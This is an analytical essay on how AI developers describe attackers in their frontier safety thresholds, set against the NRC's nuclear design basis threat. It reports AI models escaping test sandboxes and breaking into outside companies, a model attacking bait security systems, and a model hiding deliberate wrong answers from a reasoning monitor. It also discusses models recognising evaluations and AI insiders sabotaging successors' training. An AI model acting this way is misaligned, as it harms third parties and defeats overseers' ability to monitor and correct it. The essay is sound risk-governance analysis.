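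This approach is best at ruling out a danger. If biologists with PhD-level training and an unrestricted model can't write a working protocol, a civil engineer using the ordinary product is unlikely to manage it in the same time. But the high end still depends on the attacker. In one automated test of whether Mythos 5.1 could help with novel weapons, the model could process up to a million tokens, or short pieces of text. *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that this much use costs about $50 and that the human comparison group had two to ten times the resources. An attacker with millions of dollars could spend far more. The review asks Anthropic to raise the limit, show how the score changes with a larger budget, or justify the current one.

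For known weapons, Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model has passed its lower threshold, so it treats Mythos 5.1 as if it has and applies the safeguards. Another trial with novices would make little difference to that decision. The remaining risk depends more on how many people try to get past the safeguards and how skilled they are at it.

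## Naming an attacker instead of estimating an attack rate

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The study's analysts split possible accidents into smaller events, gave each event a probability and combined the results. In 1977 the NRC wrote its first DBT, which did not include a probability of attack.

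A valve doesn't choose when to break, whereas an attacker can wait for the worst moment. The case for describing an attacker and leaving out the attack rate has four premises:

1. Attackers adapt, so past rates mislead.
2. Operators can build and test a defence against a described attacker.
3. Officials can use intelligence to keep the description credible.
4. The state deals with anything stronger.

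These premises hold fairly well for nuclear plants, but less well for an AI model with a billion users.

### From one plant to a billion users

An attack rate depends partly on the defence. If nobody has attacked a plant for forty years, the guards may be the reason, and removing them because of that record could lead to an attack. Rates also change with politics and fashion. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s. But descriptions of attackers also go out of date as attackers adapt. The NRC added a vehicle bomb to its DBT only after terrorists had used one at the World Trade Center.

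An AI developer may see enough attempts at common misuse, such as fraud, to notice a change in the rate within weeks. It has no such record for attacks that could kill thousands, but it can often tell whether the rate will rise or fall. Righetti points out that a person who expects a weapon to take a year, with a 1% chance of success, is less likely to start than one who expects it to take three months, with a 20% chance. A model that makes success more likely should therefore also attract more attempts. This makes past rates a poor guide, but a threshold that names an attacker without estimating the attack rate ignores the increase in attempts.

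The second premise, that operators can prepare for a described attacker, is strongest for a nuclear plant. Guards need much the same barriers, weapons and training whether an attack comes once in ten years or once in a thousand. If they would almost certainly defeat the attacker, how often attacks come matters little.

The same quality of defence would let through far more attacks on a widely used model than on a nuclear plant. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant's guards and a model's safeguards each defeat the described attacker 999 times out of 1,000. A plant that faces one assault a century would be defeated about once in 100,000 years. If the model had a billion users and one in a million tried to misuse it once a year, they would make 1,000 attempts a year, and on average one would succeed. The actual number of successes could be higher, because a blocked user can open another account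 and anyone who finds a way past the safeguards can share it, whereas attackers who fail at a reactor rarely get to try again.

The NRC uses intelligence and records of past attacks to choose a plausible attacker, so it judges likelihood even though it publishes no rate. It calls the result a "composite set of adversary features", which means the DBT attacker need not match any one real group. AI developers also judge likelihood when they choose to name a novice, an expert or a funded team, but they have much less intelligence to base this on.

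The last premise depends on the state being able to step in, as it can at a reactor. The state can't take over when a chatbot conversation gets past the developer's safeguards, although it can act later, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. An AI developer may also face more attackers than it planned for, rather than stronger ones. The NRC's division of responsibility covers attackers who are too strong for the guards. It would not help a developer whose safeguards can stop each novice nearly every time if far more novices try than the developer expected.

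### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Ten million people fit a developer's novice profile, and one in a million of them attempts an attack each year. There are also twenty expert teams, each with a 1% chance of attempting one each year. A new model makes both groups more likely to succeed.

| | Novices | Expert teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 million | 20 |
| Chance that each tries in a year | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 |
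| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.2 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 5% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 25% |
| Successful attacks per year without the model | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Successful attacks per year with the model | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Without the model, the two groups together succeed about once every fifty years. With it, they succeed about once every seven years.

Now suppose that ten times as many novices try, perhaps because they have read about someone else's attack. They make 100 attempts a year, and with the model's help one succeeds on average. The combined rate of successful attacks with the model rises from 0.15 to 1.05 a year. Novices in an uplift trial would still succeed 0.1% of the time without the model and 1% of the time with it, so the model would cross the same capability thresholds as before.

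Safeguards that were good enough before might no longer be if novices make more attempts. If the safeguards kept nine novices in ten from getting any help, novices would succeed 0.019 times a year at the original attempt rate. With ten times as many attempts, they would succeed 0.19 times a year, nearly twice as often as with the unprotected model at the original rate.

The attempt rate also affects which group deserves more attention. In the table, novices account for 0.09 extra attacks a year and expert teams for 0.04. If only one novice in three million tried each year, the novices' figure would fall to 0.03, below that of the experts. Measuring uplift can't settle which group matters more, because the novices' chance of success rises tenfold and the experts' fivefold, but the experts gain 20 percentage points and the novices 0.9.

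OpenAI associates its High threshold for biology with a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks, but reaching the threshold doesn't show how many more attacks to expect. In the example, a finding that the model helps novices enough to reach the threshold would fit a rise from 0.01 to 0.1 attacks a year just as well as a rise from 0.1 to 1.

OpenAI says that experience with past models is an important source of information about existing risks, but that harms which have never happened may still call for significant safeguards. This is a good argument for acting before the first attack, but it gives the company no way to work out how strong the safeguards must be, because that depends partly on how many people will try to defeat them.

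### Estimating how many people would try

Righetti tried to fill in the missing number for people who might set out to cause an epidemic. Someone counted as trying in a given year if they put in at least a month of effort. Righetti compared several methods, which gave these results for science graduates or for people in general:

| Method | Attempts per million people per year |
|---|---|
| Past cases of people who sought such weapons | About 0.01 |
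| Comparison with other rare violence, such as plots to kill US presidents | About 0.1 |
| Share of people with beliefs that could motivate an attack, multiplied by the share who act violently on extreme beliefs | At least 0.00002 to 0.01 |
| Survey of experts and forecasters | At most 0.01 to 100 |
| Righetti's estimate for science graduates | 0.03, with a range of 0.003 to 0.3 |

There is little evidence behind these figures. The estimate from past cases relies on about two science graduates in thirty years who might have chosen an agent capable of causing an epidemic if they could have made one. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was more than ten a year.

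Righetti thinks biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience are about ten times as likely to attempt an attack as science graduates, partly because they know the option exists and are more likely to succeed. In the central estimates for the present, the 150,000 biologists together have a 0.35% chance of producing an attack in a given year, compared with 0.1% for the 20 million science graduates.

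AI could reverse this order. In Righetti's scenario, AI help doubles the expected number of attacks by the biologists but increases expected attacks by the graduates about 22-fold, so the graduates become the larger source of risk. This supports developers' decision to focus on people with basic training. However, if the graduates' attempt rate were at the bottom of Righetti's range, a tenth of the central estimate, the biologists would remain the larger source even with AI help. The case for a novice profile therefore depends on the graduates' attempt rate, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

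### Forecasts of an epidemic

Another approach is to ask experts for the final risk and let them combine the factors themselves. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

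The study also covered precautions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the median expert gave a probability of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. This fell to 0.4% if developers kept the weights of their most capable models private and protected those models against jailbreaks, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. The experts evidently expected developers and governments to reduce the risk together, by acting at different stages of an attack.

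These forecasts include the attack rate, but readers can't see it, so an expert who answered 1.5% might have expected many more people to try or the same number to succeed more often. The forecasters also misjudged how fast AI would improve. Most participants thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's model o3 had already done so by April 2025. Forecasters who were so wrong about something measurable may be no better at guessing how many people want to start an epidemic.

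The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* later compared forecasts with the results of the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better on the core tasks than those without it. Superforecasters, who are generalists, had predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts. After seeing the results, most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Their forecasts also moved closer together after they saw one another's answers, though a laboratory trial could not show how many people would attempt an attack.

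The participants also predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. With every other factor constant, a fivefold rise in novices' success would double the total risk only if novices accounted for a quarter of it beforehand. The participants may have assumed that, or they may have been thinking of obstacles outside the laboratory.

### Nine models of cyber attack

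SaferAI, a research organisation, has gone further in separating the number of attacks from their chance of success. Its paper *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model includes the number of attackers, how often each attacker tries in a year, the chance of success and the damage in dollars. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), also started its scenario with the number of attackers and attempts, but its participants estimated only the chance of success at one step.

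Murray and colleagues began with a world in which attackers got no real benefit from AI, using figures from police forces, government agencies, security companies and case studies. To estimate what AI would change, they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on a single scenario, in which a gang of about ten people with around $1 million uses ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They made their estimates separately, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. This one scenario required about fifty estimates from each expert.

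For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, to play five experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The results suggest that the best AI of autumn 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. More attackers, more attempts per attacker, better chances of success and greater damage per attack all contributed, and none of them was the main cause across the scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any scenario, though the total number of attacks rose in most of them. If these results are roughly right, a test that measures only the chance of success will miss part of the added damage.

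In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts' rationale was that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than those in the original data, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The fall may therefore be due more to the method than to AI's effect on attackers.

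The estimates were least reliable for the factors that capability thresholds leave out. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, perhaps partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. One expert gave a figure with AI that was only a third of the figure without it, apparently by overlooking the starting value. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

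### Objections and replies

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to collect the main problems with models like these. Several of them work at SaferAI, so they have a stake in the method, but they are frank about its weaknesses.

The most basic problem is that nobody can check the forecasts against what happened, as an insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, because no such record exists for catastrophes caused with AI. Jackson and colleagues reply that researchers can check parts of a model separately and vary each input to see how much the answer changes. This works well for laboratory skills, but for the attack rate it can show only how much the answer depends on the rate, not what the rate is.

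The models also describe a single point in time, while attackers and defenders keep changing. Murray and colleagues left out new defences, reasoning that attackers tend to adopt AI sooner than defenders do. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so their figures describe an AI whose safeguards have no effect. Researchers could add defenders' responses or replace the models more often, but Jackson and colleagues warn that more detail adds uncertainty and that the field has too few people to keep up.

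New kinds of attack are also hard to estimate, because the starting number of attackers is zero and multiplying it still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that someone would then have to justify a number from scratch. They could avoid this for most cyber crime by choosing kinds of attack that were already common. Researchers who study epidemics caused by terrorists can't do this, which is one reason Righetti had to use comparisons with assassins.

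Critics also worry that a figure such as 1.5% looks more exact than it is. Righetti notes that two scholars of nuclear terrorism, Bunn and Mueller, reached very different conclusions with similar models. One remedy is to use broad bands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion to the SaferAI study, describes a ten-level scheme covering several orders of magnitude. Murray and colleagues add that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. I find no comparable advantage in the word "novice", because a developer who uses it without giving an attack rate faces the same uncertainty, and outsiders can't see what the developer has assumed.

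Using AI models as experts raises a different objection, since the system estimating the danger is the same type as the one being assessed. Jackson and colleagues warn that its answers may be biased, perhaps strategically as models get better at recognising evaluations. One reason to use models anyway is that human experts who understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack are scarce and expensive. This is a reasonable defence for estimates of success, where the simulated and human experts largely agreed, but a much weaker one for estimates of the number of attackers, where they did not.

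Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage but the same answer about which safeguard would help most. The attack rate may not matter when comparing safeguards against the same attackers. A filter that prevents half of the novice attacks that would otherwise succeed is twice as effective as one that prevents a quarter, however many novices try.

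Choosing between a safeguard against novices and one against expert teams requires at least a rough comparison of how often each group would attack. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release requires an absolute rate. Jackson and colleagues suggest that setting or enforcing a limit on risk may require cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates. The top of Righetti's range for science graduates is 0.3 attempts per million people a year, ten times the central estimate.

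## Cyber thresholds that name no attacker

A developer has to know which potential attackers to count before it can estimate an attack rate. The biological thresholds indicate a group, such as science graduates, but the cyber thresholds at OpenAI and Google don't. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". Hardened systems have strong protections. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". Somebody has to supply that goal, but OpenAI doesn't describe this person, who could be a teenager or an officer in a military hacking unit.

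A model at the lower level, High, could enable working exploits for unknown flaws or assist stealthy intrusions into companies, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models*. "Assist" implies that a person still does part of the work. From High to Critical, OpenAI's attacker in biology changes from a novice to an expert, whereas in cybersecurity the person has less to do.

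Google's critical level for cyber attacks requires a model to provide "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. It doesn't specify who receives the uplift, whereas the equivalent level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons names "low to medium resourced actors". Google mentions cyber attackers only when explaining how well developers should protect the weights. Well-resourced states might want such a model, but Google thinks automated defences and changes in society's behaviour could limit the damage from a theft, so it recommends the same security level for both thresholds.

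The threshold table in Anthropic's policy covers known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems and automated research. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company wrote in 2024 that cyber operations "require significant investigation", but its published list of changes up to July 2026 includes no cyber threshold. Anthropic does assess the risk, and covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to meet a legal requirement.

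### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI first said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September it said that Astra did reach the Critical level, and it released the model two days later.

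Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test with 41 known flaws in a browser component. OpenAI suspected that memory had inflated the score, because in one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead recalled a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

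The tests closest to the wording of the threshold used a real browser and the core of a real operating system. Specialists gave Astra a goal, the source code and some common tools. OpenAI let them supervise after that, but barred them from offering ideas or steering the research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The specialists found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It developed a working attack on the operating system within 12 hours.

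This is strong evidence that Astra can work without human intervention. The evidence on "many" hardened systems is weaker, since OpenAI describes only two such targets. Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold doesn't define "many", so OpenAI had to use its judgement, and did so cautiously.

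None of these tests needed a volunteer to play the attacker, so OpenAI avoided the problem that weakens uplift trials in biology, where a paid student stands in for someone who wants to start an epidemic. But OpenAI also learned nothing about who would use the model this way.

### What OpenAI restricted, and for whom

Most users got Astra with standard safeguards. With these safeguards, it completed 2.4% of requests in OpenAI's tests to build a demonstration that a flaw could be exploited. With the settings for Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security workers, it completed 92%. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get more refusals than other accounts.

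Access to the advanced features began with a small group of testers. Under the current rules on OpenAI's help page, an organisation needs approval for a higher tier, Daybreak Red, before its staff can get reduced refusals on Astra. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red.

These limits also affect defenders, who often have to show that a flaw is exploitable before anyone will fix it. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

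### When the model supplies the skill

In the browser test, the specialists supplied a goal and a set of files. If a novice supplied the same goal and files, and the model worked equally well for both, the novice would succeed as often as the specialists. Knowing whether the user was a novice or a specialist would then not help a developer estimate the chance of success. The two may still differ in whether they want to cause harm, what they have access to and how much they can spend.

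OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subordinate agents at once in these tests, which not every attacker could afford. But Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so the advantage of having more money may be shrinking too.

Skill still matters somewhat. It took specialists to notice that the first copy of the browser was missing some protections, and a novice might have thought the job was done. But a novice whose attack then failed could have told the model and asked it to try again, which is roughly what the specialists did. Skill may also help an attacker choose a target or get around the model's safeguards.

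As an invented example, suppose 1,000 experts and a million novices can use a model that has no safeguards, and one in 100,000 people in either group attempts a serious attack each year. If experts succeed half the time and novices never do, there are 0.005 successful attacks a year, or one every 200 years. If the model lets novices succeed half the time too, there are about five a year. A profile based on skill would then no longer separate dangerous users from the rest, and the risk would depend largely on how often people attempt attacks.

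OpenAI does consider attackers after a model reaches the threshold. In Astra's system card, OpenAI lists three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asks whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker needs, considering both "well-resourced actors and smaller operations". OpenAI distinguishes these attackers by resources and scale, whereas it distinguishes attackers in its biological threat scenarios by training.

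A nuclear operator defends its own plant, but Astra's possible targets belong to other people, who have no say in how strong OpenAI's safeguards are and may not know they need to prepare.

### When nobody orders the attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune (2026) described the attack as autonomously planned and executed. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

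The testers wanted the models to attack other targets. No attacker profile covers this case, because nobody involved meant to harm the companies that the models broke into. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, and that the safeguards in its public products would probably have prevented it. For Astra, OpenAI now plans against both malicious users and a model that takes harmful action without a malicious user.

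A developer can study how often a model attacks in ways that it can't study people. After the incident, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did.

The figure for Astra is still not a reliable attack rate. In a later update to the system card, OpenAI warned that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish how the model will behave elsewhere, partly because a model may recognise that it is being tested.

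### Could a design basis threat include the model?

The NRC requires nuclear operators to prepare for an insider. An AI model working inside its developer's systems has some of the same advantages, since it has legitimate access and may know how the defences work. Anthropic plans to search its internal logs for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI also closely resembles a description of an insider. The system has extensive access to sensitive assets, people rely on it heavily, and it has some capacity for independent action and deception. For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned that such a system could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Motive matters less than it does for human attackers, because the threshold also covers sabotage that someone trained into the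 system by accident. Google similarly has a tracked level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it can't rule out significant undermining of human control.

A DBT could therefore include the model. It would have to state what the model can reach, how many copies are running, how well they can hide their intentions and what they can break into. Engineers would then assume that the model tries to escape and design the containment to stop it, without first settling how likely it is to try.

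OpenAI has parts of such a system. In its Sandbox Bench, which resembles the NRC's mock attacks, models attack software inspired by what the company uses internally. Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one, although OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on this layer alone. The company also monitors the models while they work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the most serious alerts go to safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

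The comparison with a human insider has limits. A rule against entering a secure area alone works because two employees seldom share a bad intention, but two copies of a model share whatever tendencies it has. Models can also change faster than people. When OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose and hide it, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases on one test, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A description of the insider based on Sol would have been badly out of date for Astra. The NRC reviews the threat every year, which would be too slow here, so a developer would need to revise the description for each new model before using that model internally.

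### Sorting users by trust

Vetted access is a counterargument to the claim that cyber thresholds no longer consider the attacker. OpenAI may not describe the user when it rates the model, but it considers the user closely when it decides what the model will do. If novices and experts can do equal damage, it makes sense to sort people by how much the developer trusts them rather than by skill.

OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and the company later added tiers for people willing to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Reviewers may now ask about an organisation, its security work and its intended use of the model. These checks bring back intent and access, two of the attributes that still distinguish attackers. Their result greatly affects how many requests the model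 completes, as the rise from 2.4% to 92% shows.

A reviewer can check identity much more easily than intent. A spy with a real job at a security company could pass vetting, and a criminal could take over an approved account. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model, and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

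Vetting also doesn't protect against a model that acts without a malicious user, or a thief who runs stolen weights outside OpenAI's products. Even for ordinary customers, the tiers specify only whom OpenAI is willing to help, not how skilled, rich or persistent an unapproved user the safeguards must stop. A nuclear operator gets that specification from a DBT.

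## Who sets and revises the profiles

AI developers write their own descriptions of the attacker and can revise them. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The attacker in its upper weapons threshold was a state programme in March 2025, a team with expert backing in February 2026, and a well-funded team without a leading specialist from May 2026.

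### Approval inside the company

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated member of staff, propose changes to the policy. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects a majority of the directors but has no vote on the changes. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a list of changes, by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to show outsiders a draft.

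The Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions to develop or release models, and makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The same official therefore helps to write an attacker profile, interprets it, and helps to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A new interpretation can change a profile in practice without changing the text, and so without a board vote.

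Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve it. The board and the trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal leaders, oversees the Preparedness Framework, which contains the company's attacker profiles. The group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and advises on release, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI formally reviews the Frontier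 Governance Framework, which repeats the profiles, at least once a year, and that executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates.

Under Google's February 2025 framework, internal councils, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, were responsible for approving the company's response when a model neared a threshold. Google has since widened its description of the attacker's resources.

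### One threshold, three attackers

In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons. A model now reached it if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A state programme could still count as a threat actor, but Anthropic no longer named one. In May the company introduced the current wording, in which the model replaces a world-leading specialist.

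Anthropic said little about these changes in its changelog. It called the February version "a comprehensive rewrite" and explained its reasoning in a separate post. In May it said it had revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Its list of versions includes a marked-up comparison for May but not for February, so readers have to compare the two documents themselves to find out when the state programme disappeared.

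Anthropic removed states from the attackers assumed in the threshold, but its public reasons for its safeguards still include them. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company justified its caution partly by citing a 2026 American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

### Did the bar move?

The May revision changed several parts of the threshold at once, and they don't all point in the same direction.

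| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | May 2026 | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's resources | Moderate | "Well-resourced", for example with millions of dollars | Probably lower, since a richer team needs less from the model |
| Help from the model | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | Higher |
| Task | Make or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Everything from designing the agent to deploying it | Higher |
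| Harm | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse | Lower |
| Baseline | Not stated | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | Probably lower, since help that earlier models already gave still counts |

The change in what help a model must provide matters most for current models. A model might halve the time a funded team of virologists needs to develop a new weapon but be unable to replace the specialist they lack. Most people would call that significant help. The model would have reached the threshold under the February wording if the weapon was destructive enough, but it would not under the May wording.

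The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new weapons threshold among the changes to the company's policy. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic said in that report that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

Anthropic doesn't accept that it raised the threshold. In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, it described the new text as "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published terms, reproduces the passage in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and notes that Anthropic made this judgement alone and that outside reviewers might disagree.

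The second part of Anthropic's statement could be true even if the threshold had risen, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. To show that the threshold had stayed the same, Anthropic would have to argue the reverse, that any model below the new threshold would also have been below the old one. That is hard to argue if we take literally its admission in April that many models already gave significant help.

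A better defence for Anthropic is that it was already applying the stricter test in April, so its practice probably didn't change when the written bar for the model's help rose in May. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders rely on the text to hold the company to its policy.

Crossing the threshold would have had a limited effect on Anthropic's obligations. At this level, the company itself plans mainly to extend its existing protections to more uses of the model. But it has promised to discuss in its Risk Reports whether it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations for the industry. In August, Anthropic still protected its weights only to its ASL-3 standard, not to the RAND level it recommends for novel weapons, so it would probably have had to report a shortfall.

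### What critics made of the change

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce expertise. He considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help, such as removing several small obstacles for a team that never needed a famous specialist.

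More broadly, Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to change a threshold or find a way round it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model just below a threshold as though it had crossed. He thinks companies have made good release decisions so far, but he wants them to honour thresholds even when they seem wrong in a particular case, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to excuse it. He accepts that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

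According to Mowshowitz, the August report also includes an estimate of how often attackers would try, which the threshold lacks. Anthropic put the chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%. It put the chance of deliberate or accidental use after a successful attempt at 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying these figures gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each threat actor. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten actors. He asks how many actors Anthropic counted, and finds the chance of an attempt too low if they include large countries that think they could succeed. The description of the attacker therefore affects the risk estimate as well as the threshold. A company that counts only a few rich programmes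 will get a lower estimate than one that also counts dozens of smaller teams, unless the second company thinks those teams almost never try.

### OpenAI's rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the company said the document, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. The finding that Astra might be at the Critical level and the break-in at Hugging Face had led to the decision. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because, Constantin wrote, the company "underestimated what it could do".

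In November, OpenAI described changes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now uses safety cases (structured arguments backed by evidence) and requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures require stronger evidence from OpenAI and give it more control over its own models, but they don't define "novice" or "expert" more precisely.

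Both events that prompted the rewrite concerned what OpenAI's models could do, and Anthropic didn't cite new information about attackers when it explained its May revision either.

### Who may object, and to whom

Anyone could comment on the NRC's 2007 rule before the agency adopted it. Readers of Anthropic's policy can also object, and the company sometimes changes the text in response. After version 3.0 came out in February 2026, readers pointed out that the passages on the definition of automated AI research and on the company's freedom to pause development were unclear, and Anthropic reworded both within six weeks. But Anthropic could have ignored these objections, and nobody outside the company had a right to see the new weapons threshold before the board approved it.

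The NRC had to answer the main objections and defend its reasons in court, whereas Anthropic's own policy requires it only to record what it changed. Anthropic can meet that requirement with a phrase such as "to better track the threat model of concern", without explaining why a state programme was the right attacker to assume in 2025 and a well-resourced team in 2026.

A yearly threat assessment, an act of Congress or a public petition can prompt the NRC to revise its DBT. In March 2025, Anthropic promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a stronger set of safeguards. Under its current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer proposes updates "as needed". An attack somewhere in the world could prompt an update, but the policy doesn't require one.

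Even in public rulemaking, the NRC kept the number of attackers secret, so people who thought it too low had to argue against a figure they couldn't see. Anthropic's profile is short, but the company publishes all of it, so critics can quote it when they challenge the company.

### Outside assessments

Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks they assessed total scores of between 8% and 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already present across the twelve, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. More than half of that 52% came from practices that a typical company had not adopted. The assessment dates from 2025 and doesn't cover the 2026 rewrites.

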